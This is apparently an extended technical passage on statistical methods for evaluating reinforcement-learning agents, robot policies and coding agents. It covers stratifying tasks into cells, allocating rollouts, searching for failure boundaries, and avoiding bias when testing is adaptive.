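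Both the number of different tasks in a cell and the number of rollouts matter. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models on simulated robots with altered hardware, using 500 rollouts per setting but only ten tasks in each of four groups. At the middle level of severity, eight models completed 76.7% of 168,000 rollouts. Treating the rollouts as independent gives a 95% interval of 76.5% to 76.9%. However, rollouts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and treating the tasks as the independent units gives an interval of 74.2% to 78.9%, about 12 times as wide. An evaluator who can easily generate new tasks should usually run many tasks once instead of a few tasks many times.

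### One feature at a time, or two

The number of cells grows quickly as an evaluator combines features. Four features with three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 cells. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses this division for Leaper, a ProcGen game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The features are the maximum speeds of cars and logs and the numbers of road and water lanes. Liu and Chen used the cells to order their 300 training levels, an average of fewer than four per cell. Cui and colleagues varied eleven features of the robot, including the camera's position, the arm's calibration and the wear on its gripper pads. Five levels of change for each, plus the normal setting, give 6¹¹ combinations, or about 363 million.

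They ran only 55 of these settings by changing one feature at a time and leaving the other ten normal. The number of settings then grows with the sum of the features' level counts instead of their product, and each drop in the success rate has an obvious cause. But this design doesn't test what happens when two features change together.

*LIBERO-Plus* ran the policy OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each of six changes and 2,000 times with each of the 15 possible pairs. The policy succeeded in 57.3% of runs with a changed camera, 85.75% with a changed background and 37.7% with both. If the two effects were independent, it would have succeeded with both in at least 0.573 × 0.8575, or 49%, of runs. Changing the background seems to do little harm on its own, but it lowers the success rate by about 20 percentage points when the camera has also changed. All 15 pairs had success rates below the product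 of the two separate rates, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the policy succeeded in 19% of runs with a changed camera and a changed starting pose for the arm, where independence predicts at least 22%.

Testing every pair separately still takes many rollouts when there are many features, so software testers cover many pairs with each test. Eleven features with six settings each have 1,980 pairs of settings, and one rollout covers 55 of them because it sets every feature. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 36 rollouts, and more in practice. Covering each pair once finds any pair that always causes failure, but it can easily miss a pair that causes failure half the time or a failure that needs three settings at once.

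An evaluator with a simulator can also draw every feature at random, independently of the others, and sort the same rollouts in several ways. For the mouse in the maze, the features might be the quadrant of the cheese, the quadrant where the mouse starts and the density of the walls, with four levels each. (If the walls leave no route, the evaluator keeps the three settings and draws new walls.) After 1,000 clean rollouts, the bounds would be:

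| Sorted by | Number of cells | Rollouts per cell | Highest plausible failure rate in a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 12 | 250 | 2.2% |
| Pairs of features | 48 | 62 or 63 | 10% |
| All three features | 64 | 15 or 16 | 37% |

Suppose the mouse always fails when the cheese is in the south-east and the walls are densest, which is one maze in 16, and succeeds otherwise. Changing one feature at a time from a sparse maze with the cheese in the north-west would never produce a failure. With random combinations, the success rate would be 75% for south-eastern cheese and 75% for the densest walls, and grouping the results by pairs of features would show the combination where it is zero. A failure that depends on all three features would be harder to detect. If the mouse failed in only one of the 64 cells, no single-feature success rate would fall below about 94%.

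### Severity levels

Some features can be ordered from a slight change to an extreme one, so an evaluator can test each level to find where the agent starts to fail. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the average success rate was 93.2% with normal hardware and 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five levels of altered hardware. A single cell for "altered hardware" would have hidden this decline.

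Testing only the hardest level saves rollouts, but a pass there implies success on the easier levels only if the levels are ordered by what the agent finds difficult. Researchers can misjudge this. In one study, robots had learned with a control loop running 20 times a second. The researchers recorded a prediction beforehand that other rates would do little harm, but at five times a second the average success rate was 15.3%.

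An agent can also fail on tasks that people find easier. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Atari games by editing the emulated console's memory while the game ran. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. They tested ten kinds of agent on 17 games with about 30 variations, most of them simplifications, using 30 rollouts for each of three training runs. Every kind of agent scored lower on the variations overall. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that Pong agents use the opponent's position to work out where the ball is going, so an opponent that stands still misleads them.

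The losses varied widely. Agents that reason about a list of objects lost only about 20% of their normalised score, and one agent with a larger image network still scored above human experts on average. The researchers also had 128 people practise a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play it and one variation for 15 minutes each. They concluded that people adapt far better than the agents. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who could keep learning while playing the variation, whereas the agents' policies stayed fixed. An evaluator who needs the agent to work in the simpler game still has to test it there.

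The range of the levels also affects the result. Liu and Chen trained a simulated two-legged walker that crossed 11% of 1,000 random terrains with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. When they lowered the maximum of each feature by roughly a third or more, the rate rose to 54.5%. Many terrains in the wider range are probably impossible for any walker, so neither figure is very informative without the range.

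*LIBERO-Plus* assigns each task a difficulty level based on how many of four chosen models completed it, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. This is a convenient way to sort thousands of tasks, but the levels can't be used to judge those four models, which failed every level 5 task by definition. *LIBERO-Plus* also began with 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of its baseline models solved. The remaining 10,030 are better for telling strong models apart than for estimating how often a model would succeed in ordinary use.

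### Grouping tasks by similarity

Sometimes there are no obvious features to divide the tasks by, for example when a generator produces each level from a seed. An evaluator can then use a neural network to turn each task into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and group tasks with similar embeddings. The groups can capture combinations of features that nobody would think to name, but tasks with similar embeddings may not be equally difficult for the agent.

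Two mazes in Liu and Chen's study illustrate the problem. Both divide a 15-by-15 grid into sixteen rooms, but one has fewer doors. Liu and Chen trained agents with ACCEL, which makes small edits to mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high, so that training stays at the edge of what the agent can do. Across five training runs, each tested with 100 rollouts per maze, the agents solved the ordinary maze 98% of the time and the one with fewer doors 28% of the time. The standard error of the second figure was 19 points, so large that some runs must have produced agents that nearly always solved the maze and others must have produced agents that hardly ever did.

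A test on 1,000 random layouts gave little sign of this, with the ACCEL agents succeeding 97.6% of the time. The generator places up to 60 blocks at random, which almost never produces neat rooms with few doors. Sorting its mazes by number of blocks or shortest-route length wouldn't have produced any either. The agents sampled their actions in the hand-made mazes but acted deterministically in the random ones, so the 97.6% isn't strictly comparable with the other two figures. Agents trained with PATH, Liu and Chen's method, solved the maze with fewer doors 87% of the time, so the low score isn't because the maze is impossible.

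Similarity is more informative when it reflects what the agent has to do. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to further train the robot model π₀.₅ to pick up objects in simulated homes. They trained on between 1 and 144 tasks, then tested in unseen scenes and on six unseen objects. The gains reached 58 percentage points for familiar objects in unseen scenes and 39 points for unseen objects.

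Results for individual objects varied much more. The method with the largest gains adjusts the model towards actions that a second network rates highly. It improved strongly on forks and knives once the training tasks included spatulas, which need a similar grasp. On wine bottles, its success rate was only 0.12 after 144 training tasks, far below that of the original model. A method that left the model unchanged and used the second network only to choose among its proposed actions reached 0.44. Training on more scenes with a single object hardly helped with unseen objects. Someone testing such a robot would learn more from cells based on the required grasp than from cells based on the room.

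An embedding taken from the agent's own network may leave out task features that the agent fails to detect. Two tasks that differ only in those features would then fall into the same group, even if the agent succeeds on one and fails on the other. The evaluator also has to form the groups without looking at the results used to judge them, or the confidence bounds no longer hold.

### Which features matter for robot arms

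Because vision-language-action models learn mostly by imitation, their weaknesses may not carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning. They are still a useful case, because several research groups have varied the same features on the same tasks. The following success rates, in per cent, come from *LIBERO-Plus*, before its researchers removed the easier tasks:

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Lighting | Background |
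|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 90.4 |

For the last three policies, a new camera angle or starting pose reduces performance far more than new lighting does. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with additional reinforcement learning, and the two have almost identical results, so reinforcement learning didn't remove the weakness in this case.

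Changes in lighting can hurt performance, as they do for OpenVLA, which has no camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT does have one. When the researchers blacked out the fixed camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. The wrist camera's close-up view changes little when the light does, which probably explains why lighting matters less to models with a wrist camera.

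Newer models follow the same pattern. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent systems on these tasks, three times each. On average, the systems completed 58.3% of tasks with a changed camera, 60.4% with a changed robot and 95.4% with changed lighting. On the unchanged tasks, their success rates ranged from 96.5% to 98.1%, a spread of 1.58 points. Averaged over the six changes that don't involve language, the spread was 14.62 points.

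The ranking also changed. π₀.₅ scored lowest on the unchanged tasks and highest on the changed ones, while the system that scored highest on the unchanged tasks came fifth on the changed ones. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.37, but six systems are too few to establish that the true relationship is negative. The researchers consider only three of their six reproductions faithful enough for strict comparison. Among those three, scores still span only 1.36 points on the unchanged tasks but 14.62 on the changed ones, and the system with the highest score on the changed tasks has the lowest on the unchanged ones.

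Cells based on camera angle would therefore be a sensible early choice for a robot arm. Cui and colleagues also found that, of their eleven features, moving the fixed camera lowered the success rate the most at the middle level of severity, to 44.8%.

A feature's label can leave it unclear what the cells will test. "Position noise", for example, could reasonably mean errors in the arm position that the robot reports to the model, or errors in the controller that moves the arm. In the same study, adding the first kind made no difference, but a two-centimetre error of the second kind lowered one model's success rate from 96% to 47%.

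Language is another example. In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewording the instructions reduced most policies' performance relatively little. But on one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction, and when the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success rates fell almost to zero. The models had coped with rewording largely by ignoring the instruction. An evaluator therefore needs some cells in which the change should not affect the agent's behaviour and others in which it should. Two tests of rewording can also rank systems differently. When Wang and colleagues used one from each of two benchmarks, the same robot system came second of six on one and fifth on the other.

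### Features that nobody listed

An agent can look robust if the class is divided only by features that its developers varied in training. *LIBERO-Plus* trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs that included the same types of changes as its benchmark, but with different settings. This version's success rate with a changed camera reached 92.8%. When Cui and colleagues tested it on altered hardware, it beat the original by 17 to 20 points when the fixed camera had moved, depending on the movement, and did slightly better with a different lens. On everything else, including a displaced wrist camera, the two versions were within two points. A test that changed only the fixed camera would have suggested a general improvement.

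For coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit programs, one such neglected feature is the state of the project when the agent starts. Most benchmarks give the agent a clean copy of a project and a request, then check the result with hidden tests. In practice, an agent often takes over from a person or another agent. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation by having three agents attempt existing benchmark tasks and keeping the work they submitted as finished but that failed the hidden tests. This produced 198 starting states for 111 tasks. Five other agents then received the same requests, with the earlier work in place and no hint that anything was wrong with it.

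The success rates on the 90 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE, in per cent, were:

| Agent | Clean start | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 |

The agents did much worse with inherited work than from a clean start, even though half of the inherited starting states already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by about 18 points from a clean start but lost to it by about 15 with inherited work. On the other 21 tasks, which come from Terminal-Bench, all five agents also did worse with inherited work, by 21 to 35 points.

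In 59% to 88% of failed runs on DeepSWE, depending on the agent, exactly the same hidden tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The agents could pass most of those tests when they started from scratch. When they inherited a predecessor's changes, they looked at them, kept nearly all of them and seldom touched the files the predecessor had missed. No agent discarded the changes and started again, although all were free to.

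These figures describe only one cell, handovers in which somebody has wrongly declared the work finished. To work out how such handovers affect an agent's average, an evaluator would need to know how often they happen. No division of the original benchmarks, and no number of random draws from them, could have revealed the problem, because all their tasks have a clean start.

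## Using the first results to direct finer testing

After its first 1,000 rollouts, agent B had a success rate of 0.986 with the reward in the south of the room and 0.230 with the reward in the north. An evaluator who can run another 1,000 rollouts can use these results to help decide where to make the finer division that *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* suggests, instead of spreading the rollouts evenly again.

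The procedure is a loop:

1. Run some rollouts in every cell, and record the features of each task along with the result.
2. Calculate each cell's success rate and confidence bounds.
3. Stop if the results satisfy a stopping rule chosen in advance, or if the budget has run out.
4. Choose a cell, using a rule also chosen in advance.
5. Split that cell or run more rollouts in it, then return to step 2.

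The rule in step 4 depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

### Three ways to spend another 1,000 rollouts

Suppose the evaluator wants the best estimate of B's average success rate. If cell k has weight w_k, success rate p_k and n_k rollouts, the variance of the estimated average is

Σ w_k² p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k.

For a fixed total number of rollouts, this is smallest when n_k is proportional to w_k√(p_k(1 − p_k)). This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. With four quadrants of equal weight, the square roots for B are 0.42 in the north, 0.50 in the east, 0.45 in the west and 0.12 in the south, so the north gets about 28% of the rollouts, the east 34%, the west 30% and the south 8%. The south gets few because nearly every rollout there succeeds, and another would add little information about the average.

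Neyman allocation is only slightly better than an even split. The standard error from the second 1,000 rollouts is 1.18 percentage points with Neyman allocation and 1.27 with 250 rollouts per quadrant. If the evaluator also uses the first 1,000 rollouts, the Neyman shares should apply to all 2,000. The south's share would then be 158 rollouts, fewer than the roughly 250 already run there, so none of the second batch should go to the south.

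An evaluator who wants to map the boundary between success and failure should test more tasks in the cells with middling success rates, here the east and west. These cells are the most likely to contain both tasks that B can do and tasks that it can't. The south probably contains few failures and the north few successes.

Supporting a claim of safety requires the opposite of Neyman allocation. The northern results have already disproved any claim that B is reliable in the whole room, but its developer could narrow the claim to rewards in the south. Neyman allocation gives the south 79 rollouts, and a single failure among them would leave a failure rate of up to 5.9% plausible. If all 1,000 rollouts were in the south, 14 failures would limit the plausible failure rate to 2.2%.

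| Purpose | North | East | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average (Neyman allocation) | 282 | 335 | 304 | 79 |
| Map the boundary (one reasonable choice) | 200 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Support a claim about the south | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

### Splitting a quadrant

B's success rate of 0.507 in the eastern quadrant could mean that it succeeds about half the time wherever the reward is, or that it always succeeds in one half of the quadrant and never in the other. Splitting the quadrant is useful only in the second case.

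Running some tasks twice tells the cases apart, as it did for the two agents in the invented room. The two results will differ for about half of the tasks if p(x) is 0.507 on every task, and will never differ if p(x) is always 0 or 1. When repeated results nearly always agree but the cell's success rate is middling, some feature of the task must determine the outcome, and the evaluator should look for a boundary.

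The counts below are invented, but they fit B's published success rate in the east. B did worse the farther the reward was from the south, so the evaluator divides the eastern quadrant into a half nearer the south and a half farther away. The evaluator sorts the original 250 rollouts by half, then runs 200 new ones in each:

| Part of the eastern quadrant | Successes in the first sample | Successes in new rollouts |
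|---|---|---|
| Nearer half | 96 of 125 | 150 of 200 |
| Farther half | 31 of 125 | 54 of 200 |
| Whole quadrant | 127 of 250 | 204 of 400 |

The new rollouts confirm the difference, with a success rate of 75% in the nearer half and 27% in the farther half. The 95% interval for the gap is about 39 to 57 percentage points. The nearer half is still mixed, so the evaluator halves it again. Suppose that, of its 200 new rollouts, 94 of 100 succeeded in the strip next to the southern quadrant and 56 of 100 in the other strip.

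If the required level is 0.9, the second strip and the farther half clearly fall short. The first strip is undecided, because 94 successes in 100 give a lower bound of 0.885. It needs more rollouts before it is split again, because splitting it now would leave about 50 in each part, too few to show whether either reaches 0.9 unless there are almost no failures.

### Rules that learn where to sample

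Neyman allocation depends on the success rates that the evaluator is trying to measure, and estimates from a small first sample can be badly wrong. If the first few rollouts in a cell all succeed, the cell's estimated variance is zero, so it never gets another rollout.

In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) simulated the evaluation of a model on five cells with error rates from 2% to 35%. A rule that always allocated tests based only on the current estimates had a mean squared error 4.7 to 79 times that of an allocation based on the true rates. Giving every cell the same number of tests had an error only 1.36 to 1.49 times that of the allocation based on the true rates.

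Their own method starts from the benefit of one more rollout. In a cell that already has n_k rollouts, another one lowers the variance of the average by

w_k² p_k(1 − p_k)/(n_k(n_k + 1)).

If the rates were known, always choosing the cell with the largest reduction would give the best allocation at every budget. Because they aren't, the method draws a random plausible variance for each cell, given the results so far, and acts as if the draws were correct. A cell with few rollouts has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method sometimes draws a high one and tests the cell again. The method's mean squared error was between 0.99 and 1.14 times that of the ideal allocation.

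This is a version of the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player has to learn which machine to play while playing. Here the aim is a precise estimate instead of a high payout. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) shows that learning the cells' variances during sampling adds little to the variance of the estimate in the long run. For k cells and n samples, the added variance is at most of the order of k log(n)/n², while the variance itself is of the order of 1/n. This holds both for a method with a fixed period of exploration and for a rule based on upper confidence bounds.

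Splitting tests evenly across cells is often good enough, though. When Morikawa and colleagues replayed the evaluation of a classifier on real online comments, an even split over five cells was never more than 21% worse than the ideal split. They also warn that allocating tests to estimate a single average can leave important groups with very few, and they recommend a minimum number of tests for every cell.

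### Searching for the boundary

Other methods choose the splits as well as the number of tests. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents one for simulated machines and demonstrates it on standard test functions and a model of the F-16 fighter jet. Each test returns a score that is positive if the machine met its requirement and negative if it didn't. The further the score is from zero, the larger the margin.

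In each cell, the method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an untested task's score from the scores of similar tested tasks and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The method labels a cell satisfying if even the pessimistic predictions are positive throughout it, and violating if even the optimistic ones are negative throughout. It cuts each unlabelled cell into equal parts along a randomly chosen feature and tests those parts further, favouring tasks with low predicted scores. Labelled cells still get some tests and can lose their labels. The search ends when the budget runs out, or when every cell is either labelled or too small to cut.

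Using a separate model for each cell helps when the score jumps, for example where a wall begins. But Pedrielli and colleagues assume that the same test always gives the same score. An evaluator would have to adapt the models for an agent that acts randomly and is scored only as success or failure.

A single Gaussian process can also cover the whole class without dividing it into cells. This approach, called level-set estimation, looks for the set of tasks on which a quantity exceeds some level. *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026) traces it from an early rule of thumb, the straddle heuristic, to methods with confidence bounds and guarantees on the number of samples.

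The simple rule of testing the task whose classification is most doubtful ignores how many rollouts each task would take to settle. Suppose the required success rate is 0.9. The model predicts 0.88 for a heavily tested location, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.60 for an untested corner, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Both predictions are one standard deviation below 0.9, so both tasks have a 16% chance of reaching it. Under the rule, they are equally worth testing, even though the heavily tested one may take thousands more rollouts to settle.

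Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, avoid this by accepting a margin around the level, say from 0.85 to 0.95. They score each task by the smallest of three probabilities: that its true rate is above the level, that it is below the level, and that it is outside the margin. The heavily tested location has only a 7% probability of being outside the margin, so its score falls to 7%. The corner's score stays at 16%, so the next rollout goes there.

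Testing can also stop based on the scores. Once they add up to 5% or less over all the candidate tasks, there is at least a 95% probability that every task labelled above or below the level has the right label and that the rest are within the margin. In a room of 400 squares, the average score per square must therefore be at most 1 in 8,000. In tests on standard functions and on the quality of silicon ingots, Ishibashi and colleagues found that their method was at least as accurate as existing ones and stopped once its estimate was good enough.

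These guarantees depend on the model being right. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that the approach applies when the quantity being modelled is at least continuous, and *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) notes that the Gaussian process must be known in advance. A Gaussian process is probably suitable for reward locations in an open room, but it isn't suitable for ProcGen seeds, because neighbouring seeds can produce unrelated levels.

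### Testing the decisions that matter

An evaluator with a complete model of the environment can avoid far more tests. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) consider agents that always take the same action in the same state. They query the agent for its action in selected states instead of running it from start to finish.

Before the first query, the agent could be following any policy. For each state, a program calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe over all the policies the agent might have. It then ranks the states by how much the choice of action affects the best achievable safety and checks which actions the agent takes in the top-ranked ones. It rules out every policy that acts differently in those states and recalculates the probabilities. A state is proved safe if even its lowest probability meets the requirement, and unsafe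 if even its highest falls short. Testing stops when the two probabilities are within 0.05 of each other in every state.

One of their environments is a small grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The agent can start on any of 49 squares, facing any of four directions, which gives 196 starting states, each a separate task. For an agent trained from one fixed starting state, 33 queries were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. With queries in random order, the program had to query almost every state. The unsafe region appeared gradually, because each unsafe decision raised the rank of the states leading to it.

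The same method classified all 25,517 states of a simulated drone task. It showed that the two controllers designed for the strongest winds were not always safe, though they were meant to be. Of the states from which safe flight was possible, one controller was unsafe in 15 and the other in 775.

For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar important states and tested a fifth of each group. They labeled a whole group unsafe if any tested state failed, and safe otherwise. This cut the number of tests by a factor of up to five, but the results were no longer guaranteed, since an untested state in a "safe" group may still be unsafe. They can guarantee results for every state only if they don't rely on groups and have an accurate model of the environment, which few evaluators of large agents have.

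### Looking for many different failures

To fix an agent, a developer needs examples of how it fails, preferably varied ones. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding them when real tests are expensive but a cheap stand-in, such as a simulator, is available. In each round, the method first picks out scenarios unlike those already tested. It predicts how badly the real system would do in each, using a model trained on the real tests so far and corrected with results from the stand-in. It then selects a varied batch for real testing from the scenarios with bad enough predictions, and updates the model after the tests.

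The researchers report that their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and earlier active methods. About 60% of its 30 real tests on a four-legged robot revealed failures, compared with 50% for a rival method. About 20% revealed severe failures, while the rival method found none. With only two repetitions, the difference between 60% and 50% could be due to chance.

Looking for variety lowers the share of tests that find failures. On a driving-perception task, the full method found failures in 24% of its tests, with a spread score of 0.78. A version without the two steps that promote variety found failures in 32% of tests, but with a spread of 0.48. Choosing tests only for unfamiliarity gave the widest spread, 0.91, and the fewest failures, 11%. The stand-in's value also depends on how well it matches the real system. On this task the correlation between them was about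 0.5, and replacing the stand-in's results with extra predictions from the model reduced the share of failures from 24% to 14%. On another driving task, the correlation in the failure regions was about 0.15, and the stand-in made little difference. All these percentages measure how well Parashar and colleagues' method finds failures, not how often the system would fail in use.

### Why targeted results mislead

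Neyman allocation, like any uneven allocation, distorts the average if the evaluator simply counts successes. B's overall success rate would be about 53%, compared with 61% under equal weights.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) is a real example from a company that makes testing software for robots. Kim tested a simulated arm that picked up and placed objects under a scripted controller, not a trained agent. Kim first ran 10,000 rollouts spread evenly over eight features, including friction and the object's mass, and 33.3% succeeded. For each of five features, Kim then found the range in which between 30% and 70% of rollouts had succeeded, and ran another 10,000 rollouts where all these ranges overlapped, of which 63.9% succeeded. Pooling the two samples gives a success rate of 48.6%, which depends on the relative sizes of the samples.

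The targeted region was easier than the boundary Kim was looking for. The overall success rate was 33.3%, so a range with a success rate of at least 30% was mostly average or better, and combining five such ranges probably selected conditions that were favourable in several ways at once. Only 31.1% of the targeted rollouts fell in the 30–70% zone, compared with the roughly 40% Kim expected from uniform sampling in the narrowed ranges.

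The pooling also affects the paper's practical advice. Kim estimates from the pooled data that the success rate reaches 50% at a friction coefficient of 0.492, and recommends not using the arm below roughly that value. But that threshold depends on the mass, size and other features of the sampled objects, and half of the sample came from the targeted region.

Kim argues that targeted testing improved a model that predicts failures. The model's AUC, the probability that it gives a random failure a higher risk than a random success, rose from 0.754 to 0.780. However, Kim gives 0.754 both for the original 10,000 rollouts and for a supposed comparison with 20,000 uniform rollouts, so the improvement could come from having twice as much data.

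Weighting the cells corrects for pooling, as it did with the quadrants. Xu and Spence (2025), in *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis*, estimate how often a tall building would exceed its limits in strong wind by testing extreme conditions far more often than they occur and then weighting the results. The same calculation would work for Kim's arm. If, for example, the targeted region makes up 20% of the original class and has a success rate of 63.9%, an overall rate of 33.3% means the rest must succeed about 25.7% of the time. The weighted estimate, 0.2 × 63.9% + 0.8 × 25.7%, then stays at 33.3% however many extra rollouts the region gets. Kim also concentrated 30% of the targeted rollouts on heavy objects with low friction, so that part would need its own cell and weight.

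### Errors that weights don't correct

Even a correctly weighted estimate can be biased if early results decide how much testing a cell gets. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time in some cell. The evaluator runs five rollouts and moves on if all succeed, but runs 95 more if any fail. About a third of the time, all five succeed and the estimate stays at 100%. Otherwise, the estimate from all 100 rollouts averages about 79.5%. Over many such evaluations, the average estimate is 86%, because the evaluator never runs the extra rollouts that would correct a lucky start.

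Choosing the worst cell causes an error in the other direction, as it did in the steady agent's ten mazes, and more cells make the error larger. If an agent's success rate is exactly 0.9 in each of 64 cells, 20 rollouts per cell give a 52% chance that at least one cell will have 14 or fewer successes. Another 20 rollouts in that cell would produce 18 successes on average. An evaluator who tries many ways to split a cell and keeps the one with the largest difference will tend to overestimate that difference for the same reason.

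New rollouts solve both problems. The evaluator uses the earlier results to choose the cells and boundaries, keeps those unchanged, and estimates the final rates only from rollouts not used in that choice. In the invented eastern split, the 400 new rollouts served this purpose for the first boundary. Xu and Spence similarly train a model of their building that needs little compute on one set of simulations and use separate ones for the final estimate, which keeps it unbiased. An evaluator with 1,000 rollouts might use 600 for refinement and keep 400 for confirmation.

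New rollouts don't prevent false passes if the evaluator keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good. Suppose a developer claims a success rate above 0.9, and the true rate is exactly 0.9. The ordinary 95% bound would support the claim after 29 rollouts with no failures, 46 with at most one, 61 with at most two, 76 with at most three, or 89 with at most four. Each of these tests alone has a false-pass chance below 5%, but an evaluator who tries all five in turn and stops at the first pass has a false-pass chance of about 11.5%. If the evaluator kept adding rollouts and checking indefinitely, the agent would eventually pass.

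One solution is to decide in advance how many times to look and divide the permitted 5% among the looks. Another is to use a bound that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced sequential tests of this kind in the 1940s. To test the claim above, the evaluator picks a plausible success rate for the agent, say 0.98, and starts with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.98/0.9, or about 1.089, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.1, or 0.2. The claim passes if the score ever reaches 20.

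If the true rate is 0.9 or less, the expected score never rises above 1, and by Ville's inequality there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the score ever reaches 20. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every rollout, or pause the test to work on another cell. An agent that never fails passes after 36 rollouts instead of 29, and each failure takes about 19 further successes to offset. An agent with a true rate of 0.98 would need roughly 60 rollouts on average.

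Each cell needs its own score. If the evaluator used the old results to choose where to split a cell, each new cell's score should start again from 1. To publish separate findings for several cells, the evaluator has to raise the passing score, for example to 80 for four cells.

### When to stop

When estimating an average, the evaluator can choose an acceptable margin of error and calculate the number of rollouts needed beforehand. After 2,000 well-allocated rollouts, the standard error of B's average would be about 0.84 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many rollouts.

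A search for the boundary can stop when every cell is above the required level, below it or within an agreed margin of it. It also needs a smallest cell size, since the evaluator could otherwise keep dividing cells along the boundary forever. That size should reflect a difference that matters in use. If nobody can place the reward to the nearest centimetre, the evaluator doesn't need to locate B's boundary that precisely.

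If the claim is that every cell reaches some level, testing can stop with a fail as soon as one cell's upper bound falls below that level, provided the bound accounts for the number of cells and the number of times the results are checked. B would have failed after the first 1,000 rollouts. A pass usually takes much longer because it requires enough evidence in every cell.

If the budget runs out first, the evaluator should report the remaining cells as undecided. In the invented example, the strip with 94 successes in 100 has neither passed nor failed at a level of 0.9. Counting it as a pass because it showed no clear failure would reward a developer for running fewer tests.

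## Looking for rare failures in cells that appear safe

Refinement starts from failures the evaluator has already seen, so it cannot guide the search in a cell where every rollout succeeded. Such a cell may still contain failures. Suppose the agent always fails on 0.2% of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest. The probability that 250 random rollouts miss all the failing tasks is 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%.

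If the average failure rate e is small, random testing has about a 37% chance of finding no failures after 1/e rollouts and a 14% chance after 2/e. By the rule of three, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2% needs about 1,500 rollouts without a failure, or about three million for a rate below one in a million.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying, the carmaker would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles, and for 95% confidence about 300 million. (An appendix puts the chance of seeing no failure after 2/e runs above 50%, but the formula given there makes it 13.5%.)

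Rare failures can be hard to find even in simulation. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 rollouts after training for fewer than 300,000. A test of 300,000 rollouts would still have had a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

Random testing takes equally long to find a failure whether the agent always fails on 0.2% of tasks or fails 0.2% of the time on every task. Searching for the tasks where the agent does worst can help only in the first case, because one rollout on the right task reveals a failure, whereas in the second case no task is worse than any other.

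### Changing tasks until the agent fails

An evaluator can search over the tasks themselves. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, using agents that look for a goal in first-person, three-dimensional mazes and do as well as people on average. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) describe the method as a local search that modifies generated mazes, guided by the agent's performance. In outline, such a search runs the agent several times on each of a few mazes, keeps the maze with the lowest success rate, changes some of its walls and repeats.

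The search led to surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal at all. According to *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), random sampling almost never produces mazes with such high failure probabilities. The agents also kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls, so a complicated layout can't have caused the failures.

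Ruderman and colleagues found that the failures carried over to other agents, even ones with significantly different network architectures. This suggests that something the agents shared caused the failures, perhaps the kind of maze they had trained on. Evaluators can also save the tasks that one agent failed and use them as a quick test of the next.

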